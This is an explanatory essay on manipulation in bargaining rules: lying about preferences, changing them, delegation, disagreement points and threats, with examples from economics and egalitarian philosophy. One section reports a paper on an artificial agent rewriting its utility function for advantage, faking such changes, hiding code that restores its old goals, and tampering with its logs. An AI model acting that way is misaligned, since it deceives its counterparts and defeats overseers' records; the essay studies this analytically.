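Under subsidised trade, Ann and Ben trade if he reports a higher value than she does. He pays the value she reported, and she receives the value he reported. Each party's report affects whether they trade but not the price that party pays or receives, so both do best to be honest, whatever the other reports. The mediator loses the difference between their values on every trade, or $16.67 on average. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism generalises this method.

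The last scheme, which Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet developed in the 1970s, bases each party's payment on the average effect of its report on the other. Honesty is then best on average, and the payments between the parties balance. But if the scheme divides the average gain equally, Ben expects to lose $8.33 when he values the bicycle at nothing. He would rather stay out if he values it at less than about $41, and Ann would rather stay out if she values it at more than about $59.

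One of Armstrong's readers called the picture proof a special case of the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, but the two rest on different assumptions. Armstrong's liar knows the other party's utilities, and the parties have no separate money to compensate each other with. In the bicycle example, neither party knows how much the other values the bicycle, and they can pay each other.

### Restricting what people can want

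The impossibility theorems assume that people may have a wide range of preferences, so a mediator who can rule out some preferences may have better options. For example, if everyone likes money and nobody enjoys gambling, giving Ann and Ben $50 each is both strategyproof and Pareto optimal.

Under some restrictions on preferences, a strategyproof rule can also use the reports. Suppose Ann and Ben share an office at 18°C. Each has an ideal temperature and likes other temperatures less the further they are from it. The mediator can choose the middle value among the two reported ideals and 18. If Ann wants 20°C and Ben wants 23°C, the rule chooses 20°C. Ben can lower the temperature by lying but can't raise it. If Ann wants 16°C instead, the office stays at 18°C. This rule is strategyproof, Pareto optimal and individually rational. Hervé Moulin studied rules of this kind in 1980.

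*Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (2025) considers limits on how strongly people prefer some options to others. If everyone values their favourite option much more than the rest, some rules that prevent profitable lies can choose an option for certain even when a few voters don't rank it first. A random dictatorship would give those voters' favourites a chance too. If people are almost indifferent between their top two options, a Pareto optimal rule that prevents profitable lies can't be much more decisive than a random dictatorship.

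The simplest restriction on preferences is that people either like an item or don't, so its utility is 1 or 0. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (Aziz and Brown, 2020) studies how to assign items by lottery so that everyone gets exactly one. It finds that even with these preferences, people can gain by lying under the Nash rule.

In their example, with names added, Ann and Ben like only a bicycle, Cora and Dan like only a camera, and Eve likes any of three books. If everyone is honest, Ann and Ben each have a 50% chance of the bicycle. If Ben claims to like the camera too, his chance of the bicycle rises to 55% and Ann's falls to 45%. He also gets a 10% chance of a camera he doesn't want.

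The lie works because the rule calculates the disagreement point from the reports. Aziz and Brown set this fallback at what each person would get if every item went to each person with equal probability. Ben's fallback is 0.2 when he honestly reports liking one item in five. Claiming to like two raises it to 0.4, so the rule has to give him more to keep his gain in line with those of the others.

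If every fallback is zero, Ben gains nothing by lying. The Nash rule then gives the same utilities as the Hylland–Zeckhauser rule, a version of the competitive rule in which people buy chances of getting items. Aziz and Brown note that no individual or group can gain by misreporting under the Hylland–Zeckhauser rule when utilities are 0 or 1. They expect their negative results for the Nash rule to hold for any other disagreement point, but their proof that the two rules give the same utilities contradicts this for a fallback of zero. So the failure in this example comes from letting the reports determine the fallback, not from maximising a product.

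Honesty can stop being the best policy even with a fallback of zero. Aziz and Brown also consider divisible items without the limit of one item per person, and let each person choose two values of their own instead of 0 and 1. In their example, a person values one item at 10 and four others at 1 each. If she raises her reported value for the others to 8, she keeps the first item and gets 3/8 of a unit of the others, so her true utility rises from 10 to 10.375.

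### Limiting the gain from lying

A mediator who can't remove the incentive to lie may still be able to limit it. In the study by Aziz and colleagues, voters divide a budget among projects, and their utilities are again based on simple likes and dislikes. But everyone who likes a project benefits from all the money spent on it, which makes honesty harder to achieve than with items that only one person can have. Aziz and colleagues cite a 2021 theorem by Brandl and others that no strategyproof and Pareto optimal rule in this setting can always give every voter some benefit. The utilitarian rule is strategyproof, but it can spend the whole budget on the most popular project and leave some voters with nothing.

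The Nash rule gives every voter some benefit and limits the gain from lying to a factor of two. A lie that comes close to this limit relies on other people's support for a project. Suppose nine of 20 voters like only a park, and eight like tennis, judo and chess equally. The remaining three each like the park and a different one of these activities. With honest reports, the Nash rule gives the park about 57% of the budget and each activity about 14%. The voter who likes the park and tennis therefore gets a utility of 0.71.

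If she hides the fact that she likes the park, the other voters still secure 55% for it. Tennis now gets the remaining 45%, because the eight voters who like all three activities don't mind which one gets the money. She likes everything that receives money, so her utility rises to 1. In larger examples with the same structure, lying can multiply a voter's utility by a factor arbitrarily close to two.

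To prove that a lie can't more than double the liar's utility, Aziz and colleagues compare the division under honest reports, p, with the division after a lie, q. For each of the n voters, they take the ratio of true utility under q to true utility under p. Since p maximises the product of the utilities, shifting the division slightly from p towards q can't raise this product, so the ratios add up to at most n. If the liar's ratio were above 2, the other voters' ratios would have to add up to less than n − 2.

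But the other voters can't lose that much in total. Whatever one voter reports, the Nash rule keeps the product of the others' utilities above 1/e (about 37%) of the maximum they could reach without that voter. The product of their ratios is therefore at least 1/e, so the ratios add up to more than n − 2. With 20 voters, the other 19 ratios add up to at least 18.03, so the liar's ratio can't exceed 1.97. For two parties, the same steps give a limit of 1.5, because one party's report can't reduce the other's utility below half its maximum.

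The proof assumes that reported utilities are never negative, so Ann couldn't force plan A here as she did before. The limit also applies to groups, so no group can coordinate its lies so that every member more than doubles their utility.

Changing the formula slightly doesn't lower the limit. Aziz and colleagues consider rules that maximise the sum of some strictly concave function of the voters' utilities, such as the square root. The Nash rule is one of these, because maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms. Under every such rule, some voter can come arbitrarily close to doubling their utility by lying, or do even better.

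## When does it pay to change one's preferences instead of lying about them?

Ann can exploit a bargaining rule without lying. The rule depends only on the utility functions that the parties report, so if she really becomes risk-neutral, she gets the same deal as if she had falsely claimed to be. Because her report is then accurate, even a mediator who can spot every lie has no grounds to object.

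Suppose Ann's utility function is U and she could change it to V. She benefits from the change if the deal she reaches with V is better, judged by U, than the deal she would have reached with U. The same condition determines whether a lie benefits her, so every beneficial lie in the earlier examples would also be a beneficial change if changing had no drawbacks of its own. The comparison has to use U because almost any change could look like a success when judged by her new preferences. For example, if she stopped wanting money, she would be content with no share at all.

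Under the Nash rule, Ben raised his share of the $100 from $33.33 to $50 by hiding his caution. Now suppose Ann is the cautious one, with a utility of 10√y for y dollars, and Ben's utility is linear. If she actually becomes risk-neutral, her share also rises from $33.33 to $50, which raises her utility from 57.7 to 70.7 points by her original utility function.

After the deal, however, Ann is left with her changed preferences, whereas a liar would still have her old ones. Suppose somebody offers Ann a coin toss that pays $102 or nothing in exchange for her $50. The risk-neutral Ann accepts, because the toss pays $51 on average. A liar would refuse and keep her $50, because by Ann's original utility function the toss is worth 50.5 points, the same as $25.50 for certain. By that function, the changed Ann would have done better to stay cautious and take $33.33. If the chance of meeting such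 an offer is above about 64%, the change leaves her worse off on average than staying cautious.

Ann can reduce this disadvantage by changing only some of her preferences. Rausser and Simon showed that the outcome under the Nash rule depends mainly on each party's attitude to gambles that might end in no deal. Ann could therefore stay careful with her savings and become bolder only about the risk of negotiations breaking down. She could also keep her own preferences unchanged and send someone bolder to bargain for her.

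### Why catching liars doesn't help

If the mediator asks the changed Ann whether she would rather have $40 or a coin toss for $100, she truthfully chooses the toss. The mediator could make the choice real. A liar would then have to give up the $40, which she prefers, to keep up her lie. The changed Ann gives it up gladly, though by her original utility function she loses as much as the liar does. Such a test might deter her from changing, because her new preferences would lead her to choices that are worse by her original ones, but it can't expose her once she has changed.

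A change of preferences also binds Ann in a way that a lie doesn't. In the example with plans A, B and C, she could force plan A on an honest Ben by claiming that B and C were each worth −30 to her. She would also get plan A if she really came to hate B and C that much. But if Ben has meanwhile come to hate A and B, they make no deal, because neither of them wants B any more. If both had only lied, they could admit the truth and settle on B, which each would still value at 7.

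### Expensive tastes

Philosophers have discussed the same incentive in debates about equality. Under equality of welfare, society distributes resources so that everyone is equally well off, measured, for example, by enjoyment or the satisfaction of preferences. Ronald Dworkin objected with the example of Louis, who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, stresses that Louis schooled himself into this taste rather than just getting stuck with it. Equality of welfare would still give him extra money to satisfy it.

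Suppose Louis and Ben share $100 and each gets one point of enjoyment per dollar. If Louis acquires a taste for claret that halves his enjoyment per dollar, the egalitarian rule gives him $66.67 instead of $50, but he and Ben now have 33.3 points each instead of 50. In a society of 1,000 people with $50 per head, Louis would get $99.90 and everyone would have 49.95 points. He would lose only a twentieth of a point because the other 999 people would pay for almost all of his new taste.

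Louis never gains enjoyment this way, so if he cared only about enjoyment, he would have no reason to take up claret. But Dworkin (1981) points out in *What Is Equality?* that almost nobody pursues only enjoyment, and that people differ in how much weight they give it. If Louis already thought that a life with fine wine was a better life, or wanted to have more resources than other people, the change passes the test. In a large society, he also loses almost nothing by making it.

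Dworkin instead proposes to equalise resources through an auction. The auction works like the competitive rule with equal budgets and ends when nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000), a book review, describes his aim as a distribution that is "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". People's choices about how to live may affect what they have, but differences in natural ability should not.

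In the auction, Louis still has $50 after he acquires a taste for claret, so he gets 25 points instead of 50 and bears the loss himself. Nobody has to find out how he acquired the taste. Some incentive to change one's tastes remains because tastes affect prices. Ann could make wine cheaper by coming to like it less, just as she could by lying, but with many bidders that gain is tiny.

Richard Arneson proposed a smaller repair, equality of opportunity for welfare. On this view, people should have equal chances of a good life, but society doesn't compensate them for losses that result from their own choices. Louis had the same chance of ordinary welfare as everybody else, so he has no claim to more money.

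Cohen agrees about Louis but thinks that justice covers more than welfare. He describes a man with paralysed legs who can move his arms well but suffers severe pain afterwards. Egalitarians would give him a wheelchair even if he were cheerful, so they don't care only about welfare. They would also pay for medicine to stop the pain, although his arms work well, so they don't care only about resources. Cohen therefore proposes equal access to advantage, which includes both welfare and resources. To decide whether somebody with a disadvantage deserves help, he asks whether the person could have avoided the disadvantage or could overcome it now.

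By this standard, the auction is too harsh on people who never chose their expensive tastes. In Cohen's example, Paul loves photography and hates fishing, while Fred loves fishing. Photography costs more, so Fred can afford his hobby and Paul can't. Paul could afford fishing as easily as Fred can, so under the auction he has no ground for complaint. Cohen would subsidise the photography because Paul couldn't help his tastes. Cohen makes a similar point about people who feel the cold more than others and need more heating.

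Cohen's rule requires someone to find out which tastes people chose. He concedes that this is hard to tell in a vast range of cases, such as that of grumpy people, who need more than others to become a bit cheerful. The rule also gives Louis a new reason to lie. Even if he is honest about loving claret, he gains if he can persuade others that he grew up with it. Dworkin's auction avoids this problem by ignoring where tastes come from, but it leaves Paul worse off.

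Dworkin makes an exception for cravings that people wish they didn't have, which he treats as handicaps. Cohen suspects that even this exception depends on whether the person could help having the craving. He asks whether Dworkin would feel the same about someone with a frustrating taste in music who had ignored a wise teacher's warning not to cultivate it.

### Sending someone else to bargain

A party that doesn't want to adopt new preferences itself can appoint a delegate who already has them. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling explained that a party can strengthen its bargaining position by giving an agent instructions that are hard to change, or by choosing an agent with different incentives. An insurance company, for instance, can threaten to go to court more credibly than a private driver can, because it has to protect its reputation in future cases.

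Suppose the cautious Ann sends Dana to bargain with Ben for her. Dana is risk-neutral and earns a percentage of what Ann's side gets. If the Nash rule applies to Dana and Ben, Ann's side gets $50. Ann would have got $33.33 by herself, so she gains as long as Dana's commission is less than a third. Ann can also still turn down the coin toss for $102 afterwards. Dallas Burtraw studied the choice of delegates under the Nash rule in 1992.

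Ann can gain more by changing how she pays Dana. *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining* considers a seller who bargains with a buyer through an intermediary. If the intermediary's contract can serve as a commitment, the seller can gain substantially by setting a minimum price and paying a commission only on the amount above it. Otherwise, a linear contract is best.

In the $100 example, suppose Dana earns 10% of whatever Ann's side gets above $60. The Nash rule then maximises (x − 60)(100 − x), where x is the amount Ann's side gets, so Ann's side gets $80. Ann keeps $78 after paying Dana $2. But if Ben sends a delegate with the same contract, no deal benefits both delegates, because the two sides can't both get more than $60.

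Ben also has to believe that the contract will hold. If Ann could privately phone Dana and promise her a bonus for accepting $30, Ben could hold out for $30. Michael Katz argued in 1991 that contracts the other side can't observe have no value as commitments, although Chaim Fershtman and Ehud Kalai later found conditions under which unobserved delegation can still affect the outcome.

Fershtman and Gneezy (2001), in *Strategic Delegation*, tested the effects of delegation in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split some money and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether they had to or chose to. Commitment can't explain this, because proposers don't use the delegate to commit to anything. One explanation is that a third player makes the game feel more competitive. When responders delegated and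 proposers couldn't observe it, the responders' share fell. Proposers expected delegates to be more willing than responders to accept tough offers.

A responder should therefore hire only someone whom the other side expects to be hard to satisfy, as the theory implies. The rise in the proposers' share fits the theory less well. Real delegates seem to change the outcome partly for reasons unrelated to commitment.

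If both sides hire agents who are hard to satisfy, they should fail to agree more often. Schotter et al. (2000), in *Bargaining through agents*, note that people who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always find an efficient deal, while talks outside it often break down. They attribute the difference to the use of agents, who usually conduct real negotiations.

In 1991, Fershtman, Kenneth Judd and Kalai showed that delegation can also help both sides. If everyone can see the delegates' contracts, it can produce efficient outcomes that both principals prefer to what they would get by playing for themselves. A delegate who earns a bonus only for reaching an agreed target has no reason to push for more.

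### Users who mislead their own software

A company that buys advertising online may tell a piece of software what an advertisement is worth to it and let the software bid, learning from repeated auctions. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) ask whether users should tell their own software the truth. They assume that the software minimises regret: over a long series of rounds, no single action repeated in every round would have done noticeably better against what the other side did. Honesty seems the obvious choice, since the software does its best with the numbers it gets.

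Telling one's own software the truth often isn't the best choice, because the other side's software adapts too. One example is Cournot competition, where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. With the numbers scaled up for convenience, the price is $100 minus the number of units the two firms produce, and each unit costs $50 to make. Each firm tells its software what a unit costs, and the software learns how much to produce.

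| Costs reported by firms 1 and 2 | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Price | True profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50, $50 (honest) | 16.7, 16.7 | $66.67 | $278, $278 |
| $37.50, $50 | 25, 12.5 | $62.50 | $312.50, $156.25 |
| $40, $40 | 20, 20 | $60.00 | $200, $200 |

If firm 1 reports a cost of $37.50, its software produces more than is best for the firm, given the rival's output. But firm 2's software responds by cutting its output, which more than makes up for the loss. If firm 2 can also misreport, both firms report $40 in equilibrium, and both earn less than if they had been honest.

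Kolumbus and Nisan prove that in this kind of competition, misreporting never leaves both firms better off than honesty as long as both stay in the market. A firm with lower costs can sometimes gain by driving the other out. In a variant of matching pennies, a game where one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ, both players misreport in equilibrium and get exactly what they would have gotten by being honest. In a third example, misreporting leaves both players better off. Whether mutual misreporting hurts the parties therefore depends on the game, as it did when both sides used delegates.

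A companion paper finds that bidding through software reverses the usual incentives in two kinds of auction. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy, but users gain by misreporting their values to software that bids for them. In a first-price auction, direct bidders have reason to bid below their true value, but users prefer to tell their software the truth. A rule that makes people honest when they bargain for themselves may therefore fail to do so when they act through agents.

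The user in these examples misreports her preferences, but the other side faces software that consistently pursues the goal it was given. To the other side, this is the same as bargaining with someone whose preferences have changed. The user keeps her old preferences, so the new ones do her no harm outside the game.

### Tough characters that nobody chose

Preferences that help people bargain can also spread without anyone choosing them. Suppose people from a large population meet in pairs to split $100. Ordinary people split it evenly with each other. Tough people would rather get nothing than accept less than $80, and everyone can see who is tough, so ordinary people give them $80. When two tough people meet, both get nothing. People who earn more money have more children, or more imitators, who share their preferences.

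When tough people are rare, they earn nearly $80 per meeting while the others earn about $50, so toughness spreads. It stops spreading when 60% of the population is tough, because both types then average $32, less than the $50 everyone would have earned if toughness had never appeared.

The toughness in this example is extreme, and milder toughness loses fewer deals. Aviad Heifetz and Ella Segev (2004) studied bargaining between buyers and sellers when neither knows how much the other values the good. They found that moderate toughness can survive selection, because the better terms it brings make up for the deals it prevents.

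In *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007), Heifetz, Chris Shannon and Yossi Spiegel generalised the point beyond bargaining. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion benefits the player because of how opponents react.

The Cournot game shows why a small distortion tends to help. If firm 1 reports a cost of $49 instead of $50, its output rises by two thirds of a unit. If firm 2's output stayed the same, this would cost firm 1 only 44 cents, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. But firm 2 cuts its output by a third of a unit, so firm 1's profit rises by $5.33 overall. A slight departure from one's best response lowers one's payoff very little, while the opponent's reaction is roughly proportional to the departure. If that reaction would hurt the player who distorts, a small distortion in the opposite direction helps.

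All this requires opponents to notice the distortion. If tough people are rare and nobody can tell who they are, ordinary people will go on asking for $50, and tough people will refuse. Tough people then get nothing from most of their meetings, so they soon die out.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) showed in *Evolution of Preferences* that if people can't observe each other's preferences, only an equilibrium of the game with the real payoffs can be stable. If they can, a stable outcome has to be efficient.

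That seems to contradict the example in which 60% of the population is tough and the money is wasted whenever two tough people meet. But the example allowed only two characters, while Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya allow any preferences. A newcomer could insist on $80 from ordinary people, give way to tough ones and split evenly with others of the same kind. The newcomer would average $44 while everyone else averages $32, so the mixture isn't stable. When people can see each other's preferences, toughness is profitable at first, but then people who can use it selectively do better.

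### An agent that rewrites its own utility function

People can rarely choose their preferences at will, and usually can't prove that they have changed them. A computer program might be able to do both. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, consider an artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical program with abilities at least as broad as a human's. They think a rational agent of this kind should use the same test as Ann, and change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off, as judged by its current one.

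They argue that an agent may serve its utility function U better by changing it than by keeping U and only behaving differently, because others may respond to the utility function itself. This requires that the agent care how others treat it and that others can at least partly observe its utility function. An agent powerful enough to ignore everyone else would have little reason to change.

In the paper's bargaining example, two agents split $100, and one changes its own preferences so that receiving less than 80% gives it enormous disutility. The other agent will probably give it $80. If both have made the same change, both get nothing. According to the paper, nobody can be sure how such an agent would change itself to gain an advantage, because the possible negotiations are so varied. The paper offers arguments and stories but no experiments.

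Some changes in preferences help both parties. Suppose an agent promises to reward Alice if she is nice to it. Alice expects that once she has been nice, the agent will have no reason to reward her, so she isn't nice. If the agent visibly changes itself so that it hates breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and both do better.

Becoming unable to lie can backfire in bargaining. When an agent that everyone knows can't lie refuses to answer a question, others will assume that the answer is bad for it. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, being unable to lie would have helped players with the $5 prize, because nobody could have doubted their claim, but players with the $20 prize could no longer have hidden it by keeping quiet.

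By its original utility function, the agent would do even better by pretending to change its preferences than by changing them, if it could deceive everyone. Miller and colleagues therefore expect other agents to demand evidence that is hard to fake. The agent might also change its preferences but hide a virus near its own code that later restores the old utility function. Its changed self wouldn't want this and would spend resources looking for the virus. Other agents would trust it less because of the risk. Changing preferences is therefore better for the agent than lying about them mainly when others can check its preferences well enough to detect a lie.

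A second change can also undo the benefit of the first. In one of their stories, an agent that wants only paperclips allies itself with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both change to value the two equally. Then they meet a powerful third agent, which loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. They agree, because they now expect enough extra thumbtacks to make up for losing every paperclip. The first agent approved each change by the preferences it had at the time, but it ends up hating paperclips. It could have prevented this by including in the first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be a loss under its original utility function. But the thumbtack agent might then have trusted it less.

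### Bargaining as if nothing had changed

One proposed remedy is to bargain with a changed agent, or with a created successor, as if it had the original utility function. The mediator would treat Ann as cautious even after she became risk-neutral, and would treat Dana as if she were Ann. Ann would get $33.33 in either case. Since the deal would no longer depend on V, she couldn't improve it by changing to V. She could still lie about her original preferences.

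Offering people only what their original preferences would get them removes the incentive to change those preferences, but only if the other side can stick to it. Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing $100, and Ann has changed her preferences so that she rejects anything below $80. Ben offers her the $50 she should get by her original preferences, and she refuses. He can now have $20 or nothing. If he takes the $20, the change has paid off for Ann. If he always refuses, the change doesn't pay, but he loses $20 each time he meets someone like her.

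Ben can lower this cost by accepting her terms only some of the time. If he accepts with 62% probability, Ann gets $49.60 on average, slightly less than the $50 she could have had without changing. Ben averages $12.40 instead of nothing. But Ann has to know about this policy before she changes and believe that he will follow it. Once she has changed, he would do better to accept every time.

Innocent changes in preferences are a harder problem. In the wine and oil example, Ann originally preferred wine, and the honest trade left her with 0.75 of the wine and 0.25 of the oil. Suppose her tastes have since changed for no strategic reason, and she now prefers oil as strongly as Ben does. By her new preferences, that bundle is worth about 0.33, while the half of each good she started with is worth 0.5, so she can't be expected to make this trade. The mediator has to know her current preferences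 to find a deal she will accept.

Others should not ignore every strategic change in preferences, either. Alice can trust the agent that now hates breaking promises only if she takes its new utility function into account. The remedy would have to be to ignore only changes that win a larger share at the other party's expense.

To apply the remedy, the mediator needs a reliable history of each party's preferences. If a person has hired a delegate, the person still has the original preferences, and the mediator can ask about them. A program's earlier preferences might be in its logs or earlier versions, unless it has tampered with those records. For most people there is no record, so Ann can claim that she was always bold, and Louis that he always liked claret.

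Even a complete history may not show why somebody changed. Ann might have become bolder because she paid off her debts, and then been pleased to find that boldness also helped her negotiate. Cohen avoids having to establish a motive by asking only whether the person could have avoided the taste or could now get rid of it. He also suggests offering someone with an expensive taste a free and harmless therapy that would remove it. If the person accepts, Cohen thinks equality requires society to provide the therapy, whether or not the person is sorry to lose the taste.

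But choosing to change one's preferences doesn't settle what one should get. Jude, another of Dworkin's characters whom Cohen discusses, began with very modest desires. Then he read Hemingway and cultivated a wish to watch bullfights. He now needs more money than before to be as well off as other people, but still less than they need. If society held him to his original preferences, as Arneson's principle would, he would have to stay poor because he was once easy to please. Cohen sees no injustice in giving him the money to travel to Spain, because he would still have fewer resources than others and no more welfare than they have.

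Finally, the remedy works only if there is an original utility function to return to. If a company builds a new negotiating program that rejects anything below $80, the program has never had other preferences, so the mediator would have to use the company's. People who inherited a tough character have no earlier preferences either, and nobody made them tough in order to win a negotiation.

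## Which disagreement points leave least to gain from manipulation?

An individually rational rule must give Ann at least what she could get elsewhere, so someone has to find out what that is. Suppose she and Ben value money linearly and report fallbacks of dA and dB dollars. The Nash rule then gives Ann (100 + dA − dB)/2 of the $100, so each dollar she adds to her reported fallback raises her share by 50 cents. If Ben reports zero, Ann gets $60 by reporting a $20 outside offer, whether or not the offer is real.

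A mediator could remove this incentive by ignoring fallbacks, but the parties would then refuse some proposed deals. If Ann really had an offer of $70, she would turn down an even split, and the two would lose a $30 surplus.

Claims that nobody checks work as demands. When Ben honestly reports a fallback of zero, Ann can claim $99 and get $99.50. When he claims $60, she does best to claim $40, because if she claimed more, no deal would look acceptable to both. Any two claims that add up to $100 are an equilibrium, in which each party gets what it claimed.

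Checking the claims solves only part of the problem, because Ann could still look for a real $20 offer that she doesn't intend to accept. She would gain as long as the search cost her less than $10. Her search changes how they split the $100 without increasing the total.

### Options that count only if they beat the deal

According to the outside-option principle, an outside option affects a deal only if it is better than what the party would have got without it. Suppose Ann and Ben would otherwise split $100 evenly, and Ann threatens to leave for an outside offer of $20 unless Ben gives her $60. Her threat isn't credible, because she would rather stay and get $50. If her outside offer were $60, she would leave if Ben insisted on an even split.

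The economists Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton, quoted in Ray and Vohra's *Nash Bargaining with Coalitional Threats* (2024), call this approach "deal-me-out". They call the usual approach, which adds half the surplus to each party's option, "split-the-difference". If Ben has no outside offer, the two approaches give Ann the following amounts.

| Ann's outside offer | Split-the-difference | Deal-me-out |
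|---|---|---|
| $0 | $50 | $50 |
| $20 | $60 | $50 |
| $40 | $70 | $50 |
| $60 | $80 | $60 |
| $80 | $90 | $80 |

Under deal-me-out, Ann gains nothing by inventing an offer of $50 or less. She still gains by inventing a larger one, but if it is below $100, she gains less than she would under split-the-difference. A mediator therefore needs to check only offers worth more than half the money.

The principle follows from a model in which the parties take turns making offers. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) surveys such models. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of a deal by 1%, and a party can leave only after refusing an offer. If Ann makes the first offer and neither party has an outside option, she gets $50.25, slightly more than half because Ben would have to wait a round to make a counter-offer. An outside option worth less than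 $49.75 doesn't change the split. If Ann has an outside option worth $60, Ben would have to give her $60 in the next round to stop her leaving, which would leave him $40. She can therefore offer him $39.60 now and keep $60.40.

The result depends on when a party can leave. The survey describes a model by Shaked in which a party can leave after the other side refuses its offer, as it might in a fast telephone market. Ann can then say that an offer is her last. Ben believes her in some equilibria but not in others, so the model no longer predicts a single deal.

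The right disagreement point also depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares parties who dislike waiting with parties who fear that the talks will break down. In both cases, the outcome approaches the Nash solution when the pressure to settle is slight. If the parties dislike waiting, the disagreement point is what they get while they go on arguing. If the talks might collapse by accident, it is what they would get from their outside offers, so Ann's $20 counts as a disagreement payoff and brings her $10 after all.

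Ray and Vohra's two-party rule considers only deals that give each party at least its outside option, and picks the one that maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs. They derive this distinction between outside options and disagreement payoffs from axioms, and extend it to groups that could leave together. They allow the two payoffs to be equal, so their theorem doesn't determine whether Ann's $20 is a disagreement payoff or an outside option.

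In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) found that the outside-option principle predicted laboratory deals fairly well, and better than the conventional method of treating outside options as disagreement payoffs. Even true disagreement payoffs seem to affect people less than theory predicts. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had players earn their disagreement payoffs. Players responded less to their bargaining positions than predicted, even though about a quarter of the time one player's disagreement payoff was more than half of the money, so that an equal split would have left that player worse off than no deal. If people respond this weakly to true disagreement payoffs, false claims may also bring less than 50 cents on the dollar, though neither experiment was about false claims.

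Deal-me-out makes other lies more valuable, such as lies about patience. In the turn-taking model, the more patient party gets more. If Ann discounts the future at 5% a year and Ben at 10%, and the time between offers is very short, Ann gets two thirds of the money. She has reason to look patient, for example by hiding a debt that is about to fall due.

The incentive is even stronger if delay costs each party a fixed sum per round. If Ann makes the first offer and delay costs Ben $1.01 per round, she gets the whole $100 when her own cost is $1.00 but only $1.01 when it is $1.02. If a mediator applied this model to reported costs, Ann could raise her share from $1.01 to $100 by understating her cost by two cents.

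### Threats as the fallback

So far, Ann's fallback has been an offer from somebody else, but it can also be something she does to Ben. Suppose they are neighbours, and Ann can spend the evening quietly or noisily. A quiet evening is worth 4 to her and 6 to Ben, while a noisy one is worth 3 to her and 0 to him. They can pay each other, and a unit of money is worth one point to each. Ann prefers quiet even if she ignores Ben's payoff, and quiet also gives the higher total.

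In 1953, Nash extended his theory to let each party choose what it will do if the talks fail. These choices set the threat point, which a bargaining rule then turns into a deal. With side payments, Ann gets (10 + dA − dB)/2, where 10 is the highest total utility and dA and dB are now the parties' utilities after a breakdown. She therefore chooses the action that maximizes dA − dB. The difference is −2 for quiet and 3 for noise, so she announces noise. The rule gives her 6.5 and Ben 3.5, so Ben pays her 2.5 to be quiet, although she would have been quiet without the payment.

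Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai call this form of the solution the cooperative–competitive value, or CoCo value. Each party gets half of the highest total, plus or minus half the value of a contest over the difference between their utilities. Ann's half of the total is 5, and the contest adds 1.5. If Ben also had a choice of actions, he would choose the one that minimized Ann's utility minus his own.

With the threat point, Ann gains from finding new ways to hurt Ben, even if she never uses them. In an example from the blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* (Diffractor, 2022), one party has an option that it doesn't care about but the other would pay $1,000 to avoid. Having the option is worth $500 to the first party.

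Ben has an incentive to hide how much noise hurts him. If he claims that a quiet evening is worth only 1 to him instead of 6, noise is no longer a useful threat. The highest total then appears to be 5, so Ann appears to deserve (5 + 3 − 0)/2 = 4. She already gets that from a quiet evening, so Ben pays nothing.

Nash also derived the threat point from axioms, which Treutlein reviews. One is that a party can't gain by losing some of its possible actions. Diffractor explains how the same idea supports the CoCo value. Suppose Ann could only be noisy, and Ben had a button that gave her 6.5 and himself 3.5. He would press it. If extra options can't hurt Ann, she must still get at least 6.5 when she can also be quiet. Taking the button away changes nothing, because the parties can agree on the same division without it.

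Diffractor rejects the step that adds the quiet option. Ben might pay generously to stop a noise that nobody chose and nobody could otherwise prevent, but it doesn't follow that he should pay the same to a neighbour who could be quiet.

Under the threat point, a party can end up worse off than if nobody had bargained. Ben gets 3.5, but he would have had 6 if Ann had done what she liked best. In Treutlein's example without side payments, Ann and Ben get 3 each if they act for themselves and could get 4 each by working together. But Ben can take an action that lowers his own payoff by 1 and Ann's by 6. The Nash rule gives Ben 4.75 and Ann only 2.5 if that threat is the fallback, and 4 each if the fallback is acting for themselves.

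### Fallbacks that the parties would really choose

If Ben refused to pay, Ann would have no reason to carry out her threat, because noise is worth only 3 to her and quiet is worth 4. Treutlein notes that the threat point assumes parties can commit to such actions, which people often can't. Diffractor therefore proposes a fallback in which each party's action is its best response to the other's. In the example, this equilibrium fallback is a quiet evening with no payment, which gives Ann 4 and Ben 6.

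A reader of the post objected that this gives parties an extra reason to change their preferences before they bargain. Suppose Ann acquires a taste for loud music, so a noisy evening is worth 5 to her instead of 3. Making noise is now both her best threat and what she would actually choose. The highest total is still 10, so both fallbacks give her (10 + 5 − 0)/2 = 7.5. She spends a quiet evening and receives 3.5 from Ben, which is also worth 7.5 by her original preferences. By changing her taste, she gains 1 point under the threat point and 3.5 under the equilibrium fallback.

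The table shows Ann's utility, measured by her original preferences. The numbers are the same whether she changes her taste or lies about it. In the last row, the fallback is a quiet evening, whatever she wants.

| Fallback | Noise worth 3 (true) | Noise worth 5 | Noise worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat point | 6.5 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Equilibrium | 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| Quiet as Ben's right | 4 | 4 | −4 |

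A claim of 12 backfires because noise then appears to give the highest total, so the rule chooses a noisy evening.

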